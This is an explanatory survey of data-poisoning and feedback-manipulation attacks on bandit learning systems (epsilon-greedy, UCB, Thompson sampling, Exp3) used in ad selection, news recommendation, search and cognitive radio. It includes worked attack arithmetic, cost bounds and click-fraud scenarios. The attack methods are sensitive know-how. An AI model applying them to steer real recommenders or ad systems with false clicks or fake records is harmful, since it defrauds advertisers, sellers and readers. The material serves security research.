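# Security threats to online learning systems used in advertising, recommendation, cognitive radio and search

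## What bandit algorithms are and how their feedback can be falsified

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and receives feedback only on the option it chose. Websites use bandit algorithms to pick advertisements, news articles and search results, and engineers have studied them for radios that must find a usable channel. They are a type of online learning system, which continually updates its choices using feedback on earlier ones. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines that look alike but pay differently can find out what each one pays only by playing it.

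*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) traces bandit algorithms to a method that Thompson proposed in 1933 for allocating treatments in medical trials. Robbins first formulated the problem definitively in 1952, and the rules now in common use became popular after 2002. Applications to advertising, search and news followed within the decade.

These systems are vulnerable because they learn from feedback supplied by outsiders, such as readers, customers or other users of a radio band. Anyone who can falsify that feedback can steer the systems' choices.

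### Three headlines, one shown at a time

The American publisher Upworthy tested several headlines for each of its articles between 2013 and 2015. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces the results for an article about gas drilling and New York's water supply. Readers clicked the first headline 15 times in 2,675 displays, the second 19 times in 2,639, and the third, which mentioned Yoko Ono, 34 times in 2,734. The click-through rates (the share of displays that led to a click), which the editors did not know beforehand, were 0.56, 0.72 and 1.24 per cent.

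Each headline is called an *arm*, and each display is a *round*. The *reward* is the number the learner receives after a choice, here 1 for a click and 0 for none. The *horizon*, T, is the total number of rounds. *Exploration* means showing a headline to learn about it, not because it looks best. Without exploration, the system could settle on the first headline after a lucky click and never try the third.

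*Regret* is the reward an algorithm loses by not always choosing the best arm. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines it as the expected reward of the best arm multiplied by the number of rounds, T, minus the total expected reward of the arms the algorithm chose. Upworthy split its 8,048 displays almost evenly among the headlines and got 68 clicks. If it had shown only the third headline, it would have got about 100 clicks at the rate observed in the test, so the regret of the even split was about 32 clicks.

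### Three selection rules

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest rule. With a small probability epsilon it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes this exploration as unguided, because the random picks ignore what the system has learned. With epsilon fixed at 0.1, the site would keep giving the two weaker headlines a combined one display in fifteen, losing about 400 clicks per million displays. Regret then grows in proportion to the horizon T. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) gives the usual remedy of shrinking epsilon over time at a suitable rate, so that regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

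The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, sends exploration to the arms about which there is least evidence. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest sum. In the common version UCB1 the sum is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current round, n is the number of times the rule has chosen that arm so far, and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin narrows as n grows. It also widens, very slowly, with t, so no arm drops out for good.

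Suppose UCB1 takes over after Upworthy's test, in round 8,049. The first headline scores 0.0056 + 0.0820 = 0.0876, the second 0.0072 + 0.0826 = 0.0898, and the third 0.0124 + 0.0811 = 0.0935, so UCB1 shows the third. If readers keep clicking at the same rate, the third headline's margin narrows with every display, and after about 270 more displays the second headline has the higher score and is shown again. The margins are much larger than the click-through rates because the formula allows for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a factor that they tune on past data. If the margins were a tenth as wide, the third headline would stay up for roughly 14,000 more displays before the second replaced it.

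Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a margin. It keeps a probability distribution over the plausible values of each arm, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. In the version for clicks that *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) analyses, every arm starts with the distribution Beta(1,1), under which all click rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A click adds one to the first parameter, and a display without a click adds one to the second. After Upworthy's test, the third headline would have the distribution Beta(35, 2701) and the second Beta(20, 2621). Thompson sampling would then show the third headline about 97% of the time, the second about 3%, and the first less than 1%. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which the probabilities of picking three arms are 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so the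 rule still tries the third arm, which might prove best, but not the second, which the evidence has ruled out.

### Why one test or one trained model falls short

A publisher could avoid all this by running a fixed A/B test, which gives every headline equal traffic for a set period, and then committing to the winner. The statistical inference is straightforward, but weak headlines get their full share of readers until the test ends. For two arms, Slivkins proves a regret bound of order T^(2/3) for a well-tuned test of this kind and √T for a rule that adapts as it goes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ye and colleagues point out that a news article usually goes stale within a day or two, so a long test can identify the best headline just as readers lose interest.

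Another approach is to train a model once on past articles and let it choose. The log it learns from has no results for options the earlier system did not show, and a static model cannot correct itself when a new headline does better or worse than predicted. Such a model can still be useful. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a 2024 language model on Upworthy's archive, and it picked the best headline in 47 per cent of tests, against 33 per cent for guessing. In their simulations, the static model beat the A/B test by 8 to 9 per cent and plain UCB by 6 to 7 per cent when traffic was scarce, but it fell behind UCB with more traffic. Their own method, which uses the model's predictions as the starting point for a UCB rule, did best throughout. Continual learning is therefore worthwhile when there is enough traffic to learn from and the options are too new for old data to show which is best.

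### Where the feedback comes from

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) lists advertising, article recommendation, cognitive radio and search engines among the applications of bandit algorithms. A cognitive radio adjusts its own use of the spectrum, for instance by switching channels. The four uses differ most in the last column of the table.

| Use | Arm | Reward | Who or what produces it |
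|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | an ad for a space on a page | 1 for a click, or the sum the advertiser pays for it | visitors to the page |
| Recommendation | an article, film or product | 1 for a click, or a rating | readers and customers |
| Cognitive radio | a frequency channel | 1 for a successful transmission | the radio link, and anyone else transmitting on the channel |
| Search | a result, or an ordering of results, for a query | 1 if the user is satisfied, which the engine infers from clicks or time spent | people who search |

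In advertising, recommendation and search, the reward comes from users the operator doesn't know, and the operator usually treats a click as a sign of something it cannot see, such as interest or satisfaction. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, give two examples of how this feedback can be falsified: customers who write fake product reviews, and malware that generates clicks on search results. A cognitive radio doesn't rely on feedback from users, but it shares its medium with every transmitter in range, and their signals can interfere with the feedback it receives.

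### Four ways to interfere

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts the attacks on contextual bandits in the literature into attacks on rewards, contexts and actions. More recent work has added a fourth kind, the insertion of false records.

In a reward-changing attack, the attacker sees which arm the learner chose and what reward it earned, then alters the reward before the learner receives it. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first such attack on epsilon-greedy and UCB. Its intended setting is a large distributed system, where one component matches each reward to the choice that produced it and another updates the selection rule. An intruder could tamper with the data at either step.

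An attacker can change the action carried out, so that the system receives a genuine reward but credits it to the wrong arm. Suppose an attacker wants Upworthy's second headline to win. Whenever the system picks the third, the attacker puts the first on the page instead. The first headline's poor 0.56 per cent then goes into the third headline's record, and the second wins. This cannot promote the first headline, because there is no worse one to substitute for its rivals. Liu and Lai prove more generally that an attacker can make UCB choose almost any target arm, but not the worst one, nearly all the time, while changing a number of actions that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They also regard this attack as harder to carry out than reward manipulation, since the attacker influences the reward without setting it.

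A contextual bandit also uses information about the user or situation in each round, such as a reader's location, so that different people can see different articles. An attacker can alter this information without changing the reward, which makes the system associate the reward with the wrong context. In *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the attacker sees the true context and modifies it before the learner chooses. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020), which claims the first effective attacks of this type, proves that small total changes suffice against LinUCB, a contextual version of UCB. The attack in *Learning to Attack* (2026) relies on observing contexts and choices, without access to the rewards or the learner's internal parameters.

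Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that an attacker cannot overwrite the ratings of thousands of real diners on a restaurant app but can register fake accounts. Their attacker leaves genuine feedback unchanged and adds a limited number of fake records, each with a value the system allows, such as one to five stars. This attacker has less power than one who can change every reward, but a fake user can rate any restaurant, not only the one the app recommended. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) considers fake records that an attacker adds to the system's history before it goes into service.

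### Three aims

An attacker may want to *promote* an arm, called the target arm, or to *suppress* one. Jun and colleagues imagine an attacker making a news service always show readers of one political camp articles that reinforce or convert their opinions, or ensuring that an important story never reaches certain users. An attacker can also promote the target arm by suppressing the others, since the algorithm favors the target when the other arms seem worse.

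Other attackers want the system to perform badly, that is, to *raise its regret*. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an adversary that pushes the reward to zero, apart from random noise, whichever arm the learner chooses. It does this in every round until its budget runs out, and the learner learns nothing from those rounds.

An attacker can promote one arm without raising the operator's regret. Ma and Zhou describe two products with equal click-through rates, which a fair recommender would each show half the time. If one seller gets the recommender to show only its product, the site loses no clicks and has zero regret, but the other seller gets no displays. They also consider a target that is worse by 1/√T per round over T rounds. Choosing it every time for a million rounds loses 1,000 units of reward, which is within the regret that standard algorithms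 for arbitrary reward sequences already allow. A defence that guarantees low regret therefore protects the operator's total reward but may not prevent this kind of favouritism. It does prevent constant selection of an arm that is worse by a fixed margin, because that would produce regret proportional to T.

### False feedback and a world that has changed

Rewards also change without an attack, as when a headline grows stale or a busy channel clears. If the third headline's click-through rate drops to half a per cent overnight, the system should switch to another headline if readers have lost interest, but keep the current one if somebody has removed the clicks. The data may be identical in the two cases. Ma and Zhou state this precisely for a class of attacks that follow a schedule fixed in advance. They show that running an algorithm under such an attack is equivalent to running it in a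 different environment whose true losses are the falsified ones.

Some bandit algorithms, of which Exp3 is the classic example, are designed for rewards that follow no fixed distribution. The literature calls this setting "adversarial", which can mislead readers into thinking the algorithms are protected against falsified rewards. Exp3 guarantees low regret measured against the rewards it receives, even if they are false, so the guarantee may not hold for the true rewards. To distinguish falsification from genuine changes in the rewards, an operator needs evidence from outside the reward stream or an assumption about how much of the stream an attacker can alter.

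The line between genuine and falsified feedback is not always sharp. Ma and Zhou's example of interference is a seller who hands out coupons. The purchases are real and accurately recorded, but they no longer measure how much customers like the product at its ordinary price.

### Why attack cost is set against the horizon

Anyone with enough false data can steer a learner, so the useful question is how the amount needed grows with traffic. Researchers call an attack successful when the learner picks the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds and the attack cost is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. A *logarithmic* attack cost grows especially slowly. As T rises from ten thousand to a hundred million, its natural logarithm only doubles, from about 9 to 18, while its square root rises from 100 to 10,000. If the attack cost were linear, with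 one round in every hundred falsified, the number of falsified rounds would rise from 100 to a million.

The Upworthy figures help to explain how the number of false records an attacker needs can stay so low. Suppose a system always shows the headline with the best average, and an attacker who can only add records wants the second headline to win. Fourteen false clicks would lift it just above the third, but it would lose that lead at the next genuine display without a click. Keeping it level with the third would take about 5,300 false clicks for every million displays, so the total would grow linearly. The attacker could instead add 1,989 false displays without a click to the third headline's record. This takes far more false records at the start, but the effect lasts because the system stops showing the third headline, so no genuine clicks arrive to raise its average again.

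A learner that explores will occasionally return to the third headline, and the attacker has to deal with those visits. Good learners make few of them. If an algorithm chooses inferior arms only about log T times in T rounds, an attacker who lowers the rewards of the target's rivals needs to act only about log T times, whereas one who raises the target's reward must act in nearly every round. Jun and colleagues therefore prefer to lower the rivals' rewards. Ma and Zhou note that, as a result, their attack requires less manipulation and becomes more effective as the victim's regret rate improves.

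When rewards have a floor, an attacker can suppress a target's rivals only so far. A click-through rate cannot fall below zero, so if the target's own rate is close to zero, the attacker has little room to push rivals beneath it. Zeng and colleagues prove that in this case, any attack on UCB that uses planted records and keeps its total effort to the lowest possible order must spend a lasting share of that effort on the target. An efficient attack therefore includes fake praise, which review manipulators tend to produce anyway.

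An attack can require substantial tampering even when the total grows sublinearly. Ma and Zhou's general attack on Exp3 requires on the order of T^(3/4) units. Setting constants aside, that is about 32,000 units over a million rounds, or 3 per cent of the number of rounds, and it is still 1 per cent at a hundred million. The units differ between studies. Jun and colleagues add up the sizes of the changes to rewards, Liu and Lai count the rounds in which the attacker swapped the action, and Zeng and colleagues count inserted records alongside the distance of each false reward from the arm's true average. Two attacks described as logarithmic may therefore require quite different amounts of work. Growth rates matter most for systems that run for a very long time on a stable set of options. In Upworthy's tests the median variant received 3,117 displays, and over so short a run the constants that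 the theory leaves out can decide whether an attack is practical.

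## The 2018 experiment that redirected a learner with false rewards

Jun and colleagues proved in 2018 that an attacker who can alter rewards can take control of epsilon-greedy or UCB with changes whose total size grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They then simulated both attacks, and the learner chose the worse of two arms in almost every round. Most later studies vary one part of this set-up: the learner, the attacker's knowledge, or what the attacker can falsify.

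### An attacker between the world and the learner

Jun and colleagues place the attacker between the learner and the environment that produces the true rewards. Each time the learner chooses, or *pulls*, an arm, the attacker subtracts an amount α from the reward before passing it on. The attacker sets α to zero in rounds that need no interference. The attack cost is the sum of the absolute values of α over all rounds.

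Neither the learner nor the attacker knows the arms' true mean rewards. Both know σ, a limit on the noise. Each arm's rewards vary around their mean no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The attack would be easy for someone who knew the arms' true means, and Jun and colleagues use this *oracle attack* as their yardstick. Suppose a rival arm has a true mean of 0.6 and the target arm 0.4. The attacker subtracts 0.3 from every reward the learner gets from the rival and leaves the target's rewards alone. The rival now appears to have a mean of 0.3, so any competent learner will settle on the target. The attacker has to change a reward only when the learner tries the rival. If that happens 100 times in a million rounds, the changes total 30 units.

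Adding 0.3 to the target's reward instead would require a total change to the rewards of about 300,000 units, because the learner would then choose the target in nearly every round. Jun and colleagues found the same contrast between linear and logarithmic growth in the total change in their simulations.

For a learner whose regret grows with the logarithm of T, the expected cost of the oracle attack is of the order of

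(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …) × ln T

with one Δ for each rival. Each Δ is the amount by which the rival's true mean exceeds the target's, plus a small safety margin, or zero if the rival is already far enough below. Big gaps make an attack expensive, but only in proportion.

An attacker who doesn't know the arms' mean rewards could subtract the same large amount from the reward of every arm except the target. Jun and colleagues tried this with two arms whose means differed by 1. Subtracting 1.2 was enough to take over the learner. Subtracting 0.8 was not, because the other arm still looked better by 0.2, so the learner kept choosing it and the attacker kept altering rewards to no effect. Subtracting far more than the difference also works, but it changes the rewards more than necessary.

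### Learning the gap during the attack

The attacker sees every true reward, so it can estimate the gaps as it goes. Against epsilon-greedy, it acts whenever the learner chooses a rival, and it lowers the reward just enough to keep the rival's recorded average at least 2β(N) below the target's. Here N is the number of times the learner has chosen the target so far, and

β(N) = √( (2σ² / N) × ln(π²KN² / 3δ) )

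where K is the number of arms and δ is the risk of failure that the attacker accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rewards of every arm average out within β of that arm's mean at every point in the run. The attacker needs twice that distance because the target's average may be β too high now and β too low later. In the epsilon-greedy simulation, with two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025, β is 0.33 after one pull of the target, 0.054 after a hundred and 0.007 after ten thousand. The attacker therefore insists on a wide gap early on, when it knows little, and relaxes the requirement as evidence comes in.

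The size of each change follows from arithmetic on averages. If the learner has pulled the rival n times and the next true reward is r, then

α = n × (recorded average) + r − (n + 1) × (highest average allowed)

and the attacker does nothing if the result is negative. Suppose an attacker arrives when a rival has a mean of 0.6 after 10 pulls and must bring it down to 0.3. If the next true reward is 0.6, it must be lowered by 6 + 0.6 − 3.3 = 3.3. On the following pull, with another true reward of 0.6, the sum is 3.3 + 0.6 − 3.6, and lowering the reward by 0.3 suffices. One heavy intervention corrects the history, and after that each visit to the rival costs about as much as the gap.

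The large reward change the attacker needs grows with the number of past pulls. After 10,000 pulls at the same mean, the attacker must lower a single reward by about 3,000. The theorems assume the attacker is present almost from the start, so their small total reward changes do not apply to an attack on a system that already has a long record for the same arms. A news site's past protects it less than this suggests, because each new article starts with no record.

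A more basic difficulty is that the falsified reward in the example is 0.6 − 3.3 = −2.7, and no click or star rating can have that value. Even a crude check on incoming data would reject it. With a floor of zero on rewards, the attacker would need ten pulls in a row with a reward of zero to lower the average from 0.6 to 0.3. The total falsification over those ten pulls is 6 units with or without the floor, but an attacker who can use any value gets the full effect after one pull, and the learner may then avoid the rival for a very long time. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that they place no upper limit on the size of a change and that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. Because their model does not carry over directly to systems that learn from clicks or ratings, Zeng and colleagues later built an attack out of valid ratings.

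### What happened to epsilon-greedy and UCB

Jun and colleagues fairly call their simulations "toy experiments". The simulations used two arms, bell-shaped noise and no data from a real service. They averaged the results for epsilon-greedy over 1,000 runs and ran UCB 100 times. The target was the worse arm in both cases.

With epsilon-greedy, the learner chose the target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. The probability of a random choice in round t was 1/t, which gives only about eight random choices after the opening rounds, half for each arm. The arm that looks worse is rarely chosen otherwise. The attacker cannot influence the random choices and can only switch which arm looks worse, so the target was chosen as often under attack as the other arm was without it.

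UCB fared worse. Over ten million rounds, the attacked learner chose the inferior target arm in all but 2 rounds, whereas an undisturbed learner chose it only 156 times, to check its value. UCB makes no random choices, so the attacker can delay its return to an arm. In the version that Jun and colleagues use, the margin is 3σ√(ln t / n). With σ = 0.1, an arm with two pulls has a margin of 0.85 by round ten million. If the attacker has pushed that arm's average more than 0.85 below the target's, the learner will not return to it within the run.

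The theorems put this in general terms. For epsilon-greedy with exploration shrinking in proportion to 1/t, the total cost is at most of the order of

(sum of the gaps) × ln T + σK × √(ln T)

leaving out still slower terms. The gaps dominate in a long run and the noise matters less and less. The proof also shows what happens if exploration does not shrink. A learner that picks one of two arms at random in a tenth of all rounds gives the rival 5 per cent of the traffic for ever, and the attacker must falsify rewards in that 5 per cent for ever.

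For UCB the attacker picks an extra margin, Δ₀, by which to depress the rivals. The learner then chooses the rivals, taken together, at most

(K − 1) × (2 + (9σ² / Δ₀²) × ln T)

times. With two arms and both σ and Δ₀ at 0.1, that is 147 rounds in ten million. A margin of about σ gives a total cost of the order of ln T, slightly worse than against epsilon-greedy. If the attacker knows T in advance and sets the margin at about σ√(ln T), the part of the cost that grows falls to the order of Kσ√(ln T), and the gaps between the arms contribute only a fixed amount. This beats the oracle attack, because the oracle attacker does not exploit the way UCB decides when to explore.

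### How cheap an attack can be

Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know T could do equally well. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, showed that one could. Zuo's attacker increases the required gap by a tenth each time the learner pulls the rival. The gap grows exponentially with the number of pulls, while UCB's margin grows only with √(ln t), so the learner soon almost stops pulling that rival. By Zuo's formula, the learner pulls each rival at most 15 times in ten million rounds and 19 times in a hundred trillion.

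Zuo also proved the first lower bounds, that is, amounts below which no attack of this kind can succeed. Take two arms whose means differ by Δ. Anyone who wants to hold the better arm to less than a certain fixed fraction of UCB's rounds must spend at least on the order of

Δ + σ√(ln T)

with high probability. UCB gives even a barely tested arm the benefit of the doubt, and the attacker has to outweigh that benefit at least once. His own attack comes within a very slowly growing factor of this minimum. Against epsilon-greedy the minimum is of the order of Δ × ln T, because random exploration brings the better arm back about ln T times and the attacker has to cancel its advantage on each visit. When ln T doubles, √(ln T) grows by only about 40 per cent.

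Zuo concludes that UCB, which he regards as arguably the most popular bandit algorithm, may also be the easiest to exploit. This assumes that the attacker knows the learner is UCB and can send it rewards of any size. If the size of rewards is limited, the minimum attack required can rise steeply. Zeng and colleagues find that an attacker who can only plant valid records in advance needs on the order of T^(2/3) × (K ln T)^(1/3) of them when the target's mean is close to the lowest possible reward.

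### Attacking an unknown learner

An outsider usually cannot tell which algorithm a website runs. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack that does not require this knowledge. The attacker estimates the gap between the rival and the target from the true rewards, adds a β for the uncertainty about each of the two arms, and subtracts the total from the rival's reward. This makes every reward from the rival look like that of a worse arm, without steering the learner's running average towards a particular value. A learner that is good at finding the best arm will therefore come to favour the target, whatever algorithm it uses.

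They prove that this succeeds against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, and that the total change to the rewards also grows logarithmically. The result covers Thompson sampling, which Jun and colleagues had left for later. In simulations over 100,000 rounds, the general attack had to change rewards by slightly more in total than the specialised one against epsilon-greedy, and by much more against UCB. It also required more change against UCB than against Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy. This is compatible with Zuo's different ranking because UCB keeps returning to arms that look inferior. An attacker who merely makes the rival look inferior must therefore alter rewards on many visits, whereas one who knows the rule can stop the visits altogether.

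Liu and Shroff describe their theorem as the first to show that no good bandit algorithm can withstand attacks during operation. They qualify this by noting that their attacker sees the learner's choice before acting. Studies that produce robust algorithms require the attacker to commit to its changes for all the arms before the learner chooses, so a learner that partly randomizes its choices can avoid some of the damage. Liu and Shroff also set no limit on the total amount by which their attacker can change the rewards.

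Liu and Shroff also studied an attacker with less frequent access. A news site may serve readers all day with a fixed rule and update the rule at night from the day's log. An attacker who reaches the log before the update can look for the smallest set of changes that ranks the target first. For epsilon-greedy and UCB, this is a standard optimisation problem that ordinary software can solve. Liu and Shroff ran 1,000 trials for each learner, with five arms and 1,000 logged rounds in each trial. The target had a mean reward of 0, and the other arms had random means between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded. The changes, measured by the square root of their summed squares, came to less than 10 per cent of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 5 per cent for Thompson sampling and 2 per cent for UCB. Their criterion for success was modest, since the learner only had to prefer the target at its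 next choice, and they did not track its later choices.

### Learners that expect arbitrary rewards

Ma and Zhou's attack on Exp3 and related algorithms uses losses instead of rewards. Losses range from 0 to 1, with 1 the worst, and every falsified loss must stay in that range. The attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm, only an upper bound on how fast its regret grows. This bound is proportional to T^a, where a is ½ for Exp3.

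Suppose the target's loss is always at least ρ below the maximum of 1. The attacker reports a loss of 1 whenever the learner picks a rival and leaves the target's losses as they are. Each choice of a rival then gives the learner a reported loss at least ρ higher than the target's. The learner guarantees that its total excess loss stays below M × T^a for some constant M, so it can choose rivals at most M × T^a / ρ times. The attacker changes the loss by at most 1 each time, so the total change has the same limit.

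Ma and Zhou tried this on Exp3 with two arms. The target arm had a constant loss of 0.5, and the other arm had a constant loss of 0. They averaged the results of ten runs for each horizon.

| Rounds | Share of rounds in which Exp3 chose the target | Total attack cost | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 | 0.04 |
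| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 0.01 |

Without an attack, Exp3 chose the target in 1.5 per cent of a million rounds. The amount of tampering falls as a share of the total, as the theory predicts, but 14,500 units is far more than the simulated attacks on UCB required. The difference arises partly because Exp3 explores more and partly because the attacker is limited in what it may report. Ma and Zhou prove that attackers who do not know the algorithm cannot avoid tampering of order T^a against some learners.

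The researchers ran the same attack on ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 that tolerates a corruption budget fixed in advance. With budgets of T^0.5, T^0.7 and T^0.9, or about 1,000, 16,000 and 250,000 units over a million rounds, ExpRb still chose the attacker's target in 98.3, 89.7 and 63.2 per cent of rounds. The attacker used 17,300, 103,000 and 368,000 units, exceeding the budget every time, so the results are limited evidence about ExpRb's guarantee, which covers only corruption within the budget. They do show that a larger assumed budget makes the attack require more corruption and succeed in fewer rounds.

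A target that always suffers the maximum loss is harder to promote, because the attacker cannot make any rival look worse. Ma and Zhou's general attack therefore also lowers the target's loss slightly, by an amount that shrinks over time. Exp3 chose such a target in 92.4 per cent of a million rounds, up from 0.8 per cent, with changes to the losses totalling 114,000 units. This model is closer to clicks than the 2018 one but still doesn't match them, because the reduction is about 0.03 by the millionth round and the attacker would have to report three hundredths of a click. An unclicked ad also counts as a maximum loss, so a system learning from clicks faces the harder case most of the time.

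### Swapping the choice instead of the reward

Liu and Lai study an attacker who replaces the learner's chosen arm with another but does not alter the rewards. Every reward is genuine and within the normal range, so the −2.7 problem does not arise.

The attacker does best by substituting the worst arm, but it does not know which arm that is. Unlike the learner, it knows which arm really produced each reward, so it can estimate each arm's mean accurately. In Liu and Lai's attack, it calculates a pessimistic value for each arm, the average reward minus a margin for uncertainty, and substitutes the arm with the lowest value. The attacker is thus running its own bandit algorithm, a reversed form of UCB, to find the worst arm. Before long it substitutes that arm in almost every swap, and the learner's recorded averages for all the target's rivals fall towards the worst arm's mean. The target keeps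 its true average, which ends up the highest.

The number of swaps grows with ln T and roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the target and the worst arm, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it. Liu and Lai simulated ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0 and targeted the second worst, with a mean of 0.2. Over ten million rounds, UCB chose the target arm very often.

The arm at 0.1 would have been a harder target, because every substitute for a rival would be at least as good as the target. The attacker could at most make all the rivals look equal to it. UCB divides its choices among equal arms, so it would keep choosing the rivals in a large share of rounds, and each of those choices would need another swap. The attacker could also raise the target's record by swapping in a better arm when the learner chooses the target. But the improvement fades as the target's genuine rewards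 accumulate, so holding the average up by a fixed amount takes swaps in a fixed share of all rounds, and the attacker has no way to do it with only a few.

Liu and Lai's formal result is narrower than that reasoning. They prove that if an attacker makes only a logarithmic number of swaps, UCB will still choose arms other than the worst in at least about T^b of T rounds, for any b below 9/(64K), where K is the number of arms. With ten arms, b is about 0.014, and ten million to that power is 1.25, so the bound is almost meaningless for a run of realistic length. The theorem also leaves open whether an attacker could succeed with a larger but still sublinear number of swaps. Liu and Lai separately present a defense, a version of UCB that allows for a known maximum number of swaps.

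### Who could hold that position

All of these attackers see what the learner chose, and most of them can change the reward it receives in any round. In the distributed system that Jun and colleagues have in mind, an employee, an intruder or an outside firm that handles the click logs would have the access the model requires if they could write to the data in transit. Such an attacker might also be able to change the selection rule itself, but tampering with rewards would leave the code untouched and the learner apparently working as designed. Liu and Shroff's nightly update makes the attack easier, because the attacker needs access to the log once a day rather than to live traffic.

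To swap an action, the attacker has to control what appears on the page after the server has made its choice. Software in a reader's browser could replace one headline with another, but only for readers who had the software. The malware that Ma and Zhou mention is similarly limited, since it can generate clicks only from the machines it has infected.

People without access to the operator's systems are in an even weaker position. Zeng and colleagues object that adding fake users in every round is highly impractical. A fake user also cannot erase someone else's click. Suppose one in a hundred of the visitors shown each ad is fake, and real people click the rival ad 5 per cent of the time and the target ad 4 per cent. If the fakes never click the rival, its observed rate falls only to 4.95 per cent, which is still higher than the target's. If they also click the target every time, the target's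 rate rises to 4.96 per cent, just above the rival's.

For this attacker, nearly all the effect comes from pushing the target up rather than dragging the rival down, the reverse of the 2018 advice. Keeping the target in front takes one false click for every hundred displays, so the total grows linearly with the number of displays. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on what a false click costs and what the extra displays are worth.

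## Display advertising and click fraud

In pay-per-click advertising, the ad network, which places ads on other firms' pages, bills the advertiser for false clicks as well as real ones. The network also uses these clicks to estimate how often people click an ad, and the estimate helps determine which ad the next visitor sees and what the next click costs. An attacker may target the money or the estimate, and most of the public evidence concerns the money.

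### Why ad selection needs exploration

A new ad has no history, so the network has to start with an assumed click-through rate. Genuine clicks are too rare to correct a bad assumption quickly. An ad that people click in 2 per cent of displays has a 13 per cent chance of getting no clicks in its first hundred displays. Without exploration, the system might then stop showing the ad for good, because it can't get clicks without being shown.

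The same scarcity of data makes a new ad's click rate easy to distort. Three false clicks would lift an ad with 2 clicks in 100 displays to 5 in 103, or 4.9 per cent. An ad with 2,000 clicks in 100,000 displays would need 3,000 false clicks to reach the same rate.

Chapelle and Li, two researchers at Yahoo, reported an early test of exploration in display advertising in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011). They used real ads and real page visits but simulated the clicks. An average of 1,364 of their 66,373 ads were eligible for each visit, so a log of past traffic would seldom contain the ad that a new rule selected. They therefore generated clicks from a formula whose weights they had learned from real clicks and then altered. The algorithms chose ads for about 13,000 visits an hour and updated their predictions at the end of each hour.

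Over four days, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, 3.72 per cent in its best setting. LinUCB, the contextual version of UCB, had a regret of 4.14 per cent, and epsilon-greedy had 4.98 per cent. A rule that never explored on purpose had 5.00 per cent, and random choice had 31.95 per cent. Chapelle and Li at first found it surprising that the non-exploring rule did so much better than random choice, since it started with no knowledge of the click-through rates. They suggest that the constantly changing visitors and pages made it try different ads anyway.

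Advertising systems usually process clicks in batches, which delays the feedback their learning algorithms receive. In a separate simulation by Chapelle and Li, with ten options that changed over time and a million rounds, UCB's regret rose from 24,145 with immediate feedback to 226,220 when feedback arrived every thousand rounds. Thompson sampling's regret rose from 9,105 to 59,256. UCB repeats the same choice until new data arrive, whereas Thompson sampling keeps varying its choices.

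None of these simulations included false clicks, but the prediction model suggests how their effects would spread. It learned from features of the visitor, the page and the ad, including the identities of the advertiser and the publisher. A false click on one ad would therefore also raise the predictions for other ads from the same advertiser and for other ads on the same page.

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports on a live Android app store that has about 40 million monthly users and charges advertisers for each install. Each arm was a number of ads, from one to six, to place above the ordinary search results. In a first experiment, showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by 43 per cent and reduced installs by 5 per cent.

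The adaptive rule that followed averages the revenue and installs from recent searches for the same term, separately for each number of ads. It combines the two averages into one score and picks the number of ads with the highest score. Ninety per cent of users saw the number it picked. The other 10 per cent stayed in groups that always saw the same number of ads. One group, with 5 per cent of users, saw one ad, and five groups of 1 per cent saw two, three, four, five and six ads respectively. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan kept people in fixed groups because seeing many ads can change how someone searches later, and an experiment that randomised each search would miss that effect.

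Over 22 days and 77.6 million searches, the adaptive rule earned about as much as always showing five ads and produced about 3 per cent more installs. The best fixed number of ads had risen from three in the first experiment to five, so a store that stopped exploring after that experiment would have kept the wrong setting.

The study did not examine fraud, but its design bases some estimates on little data. If the adaptive rule shows few ads for a search term, nearly all the data on showing six ads comes from 1 per cent of users. In the first experiment, people who saw six ads installed about 0.57 apps per search, against 0.62 for those who saw one. If the six-ad group had made 100 recent searches for a term, averaging 0.57 installs each, ten more searches that each ended in an install would raise the average to 0.61. To do this, an attacker would need devices that the store had assigned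 to that group.

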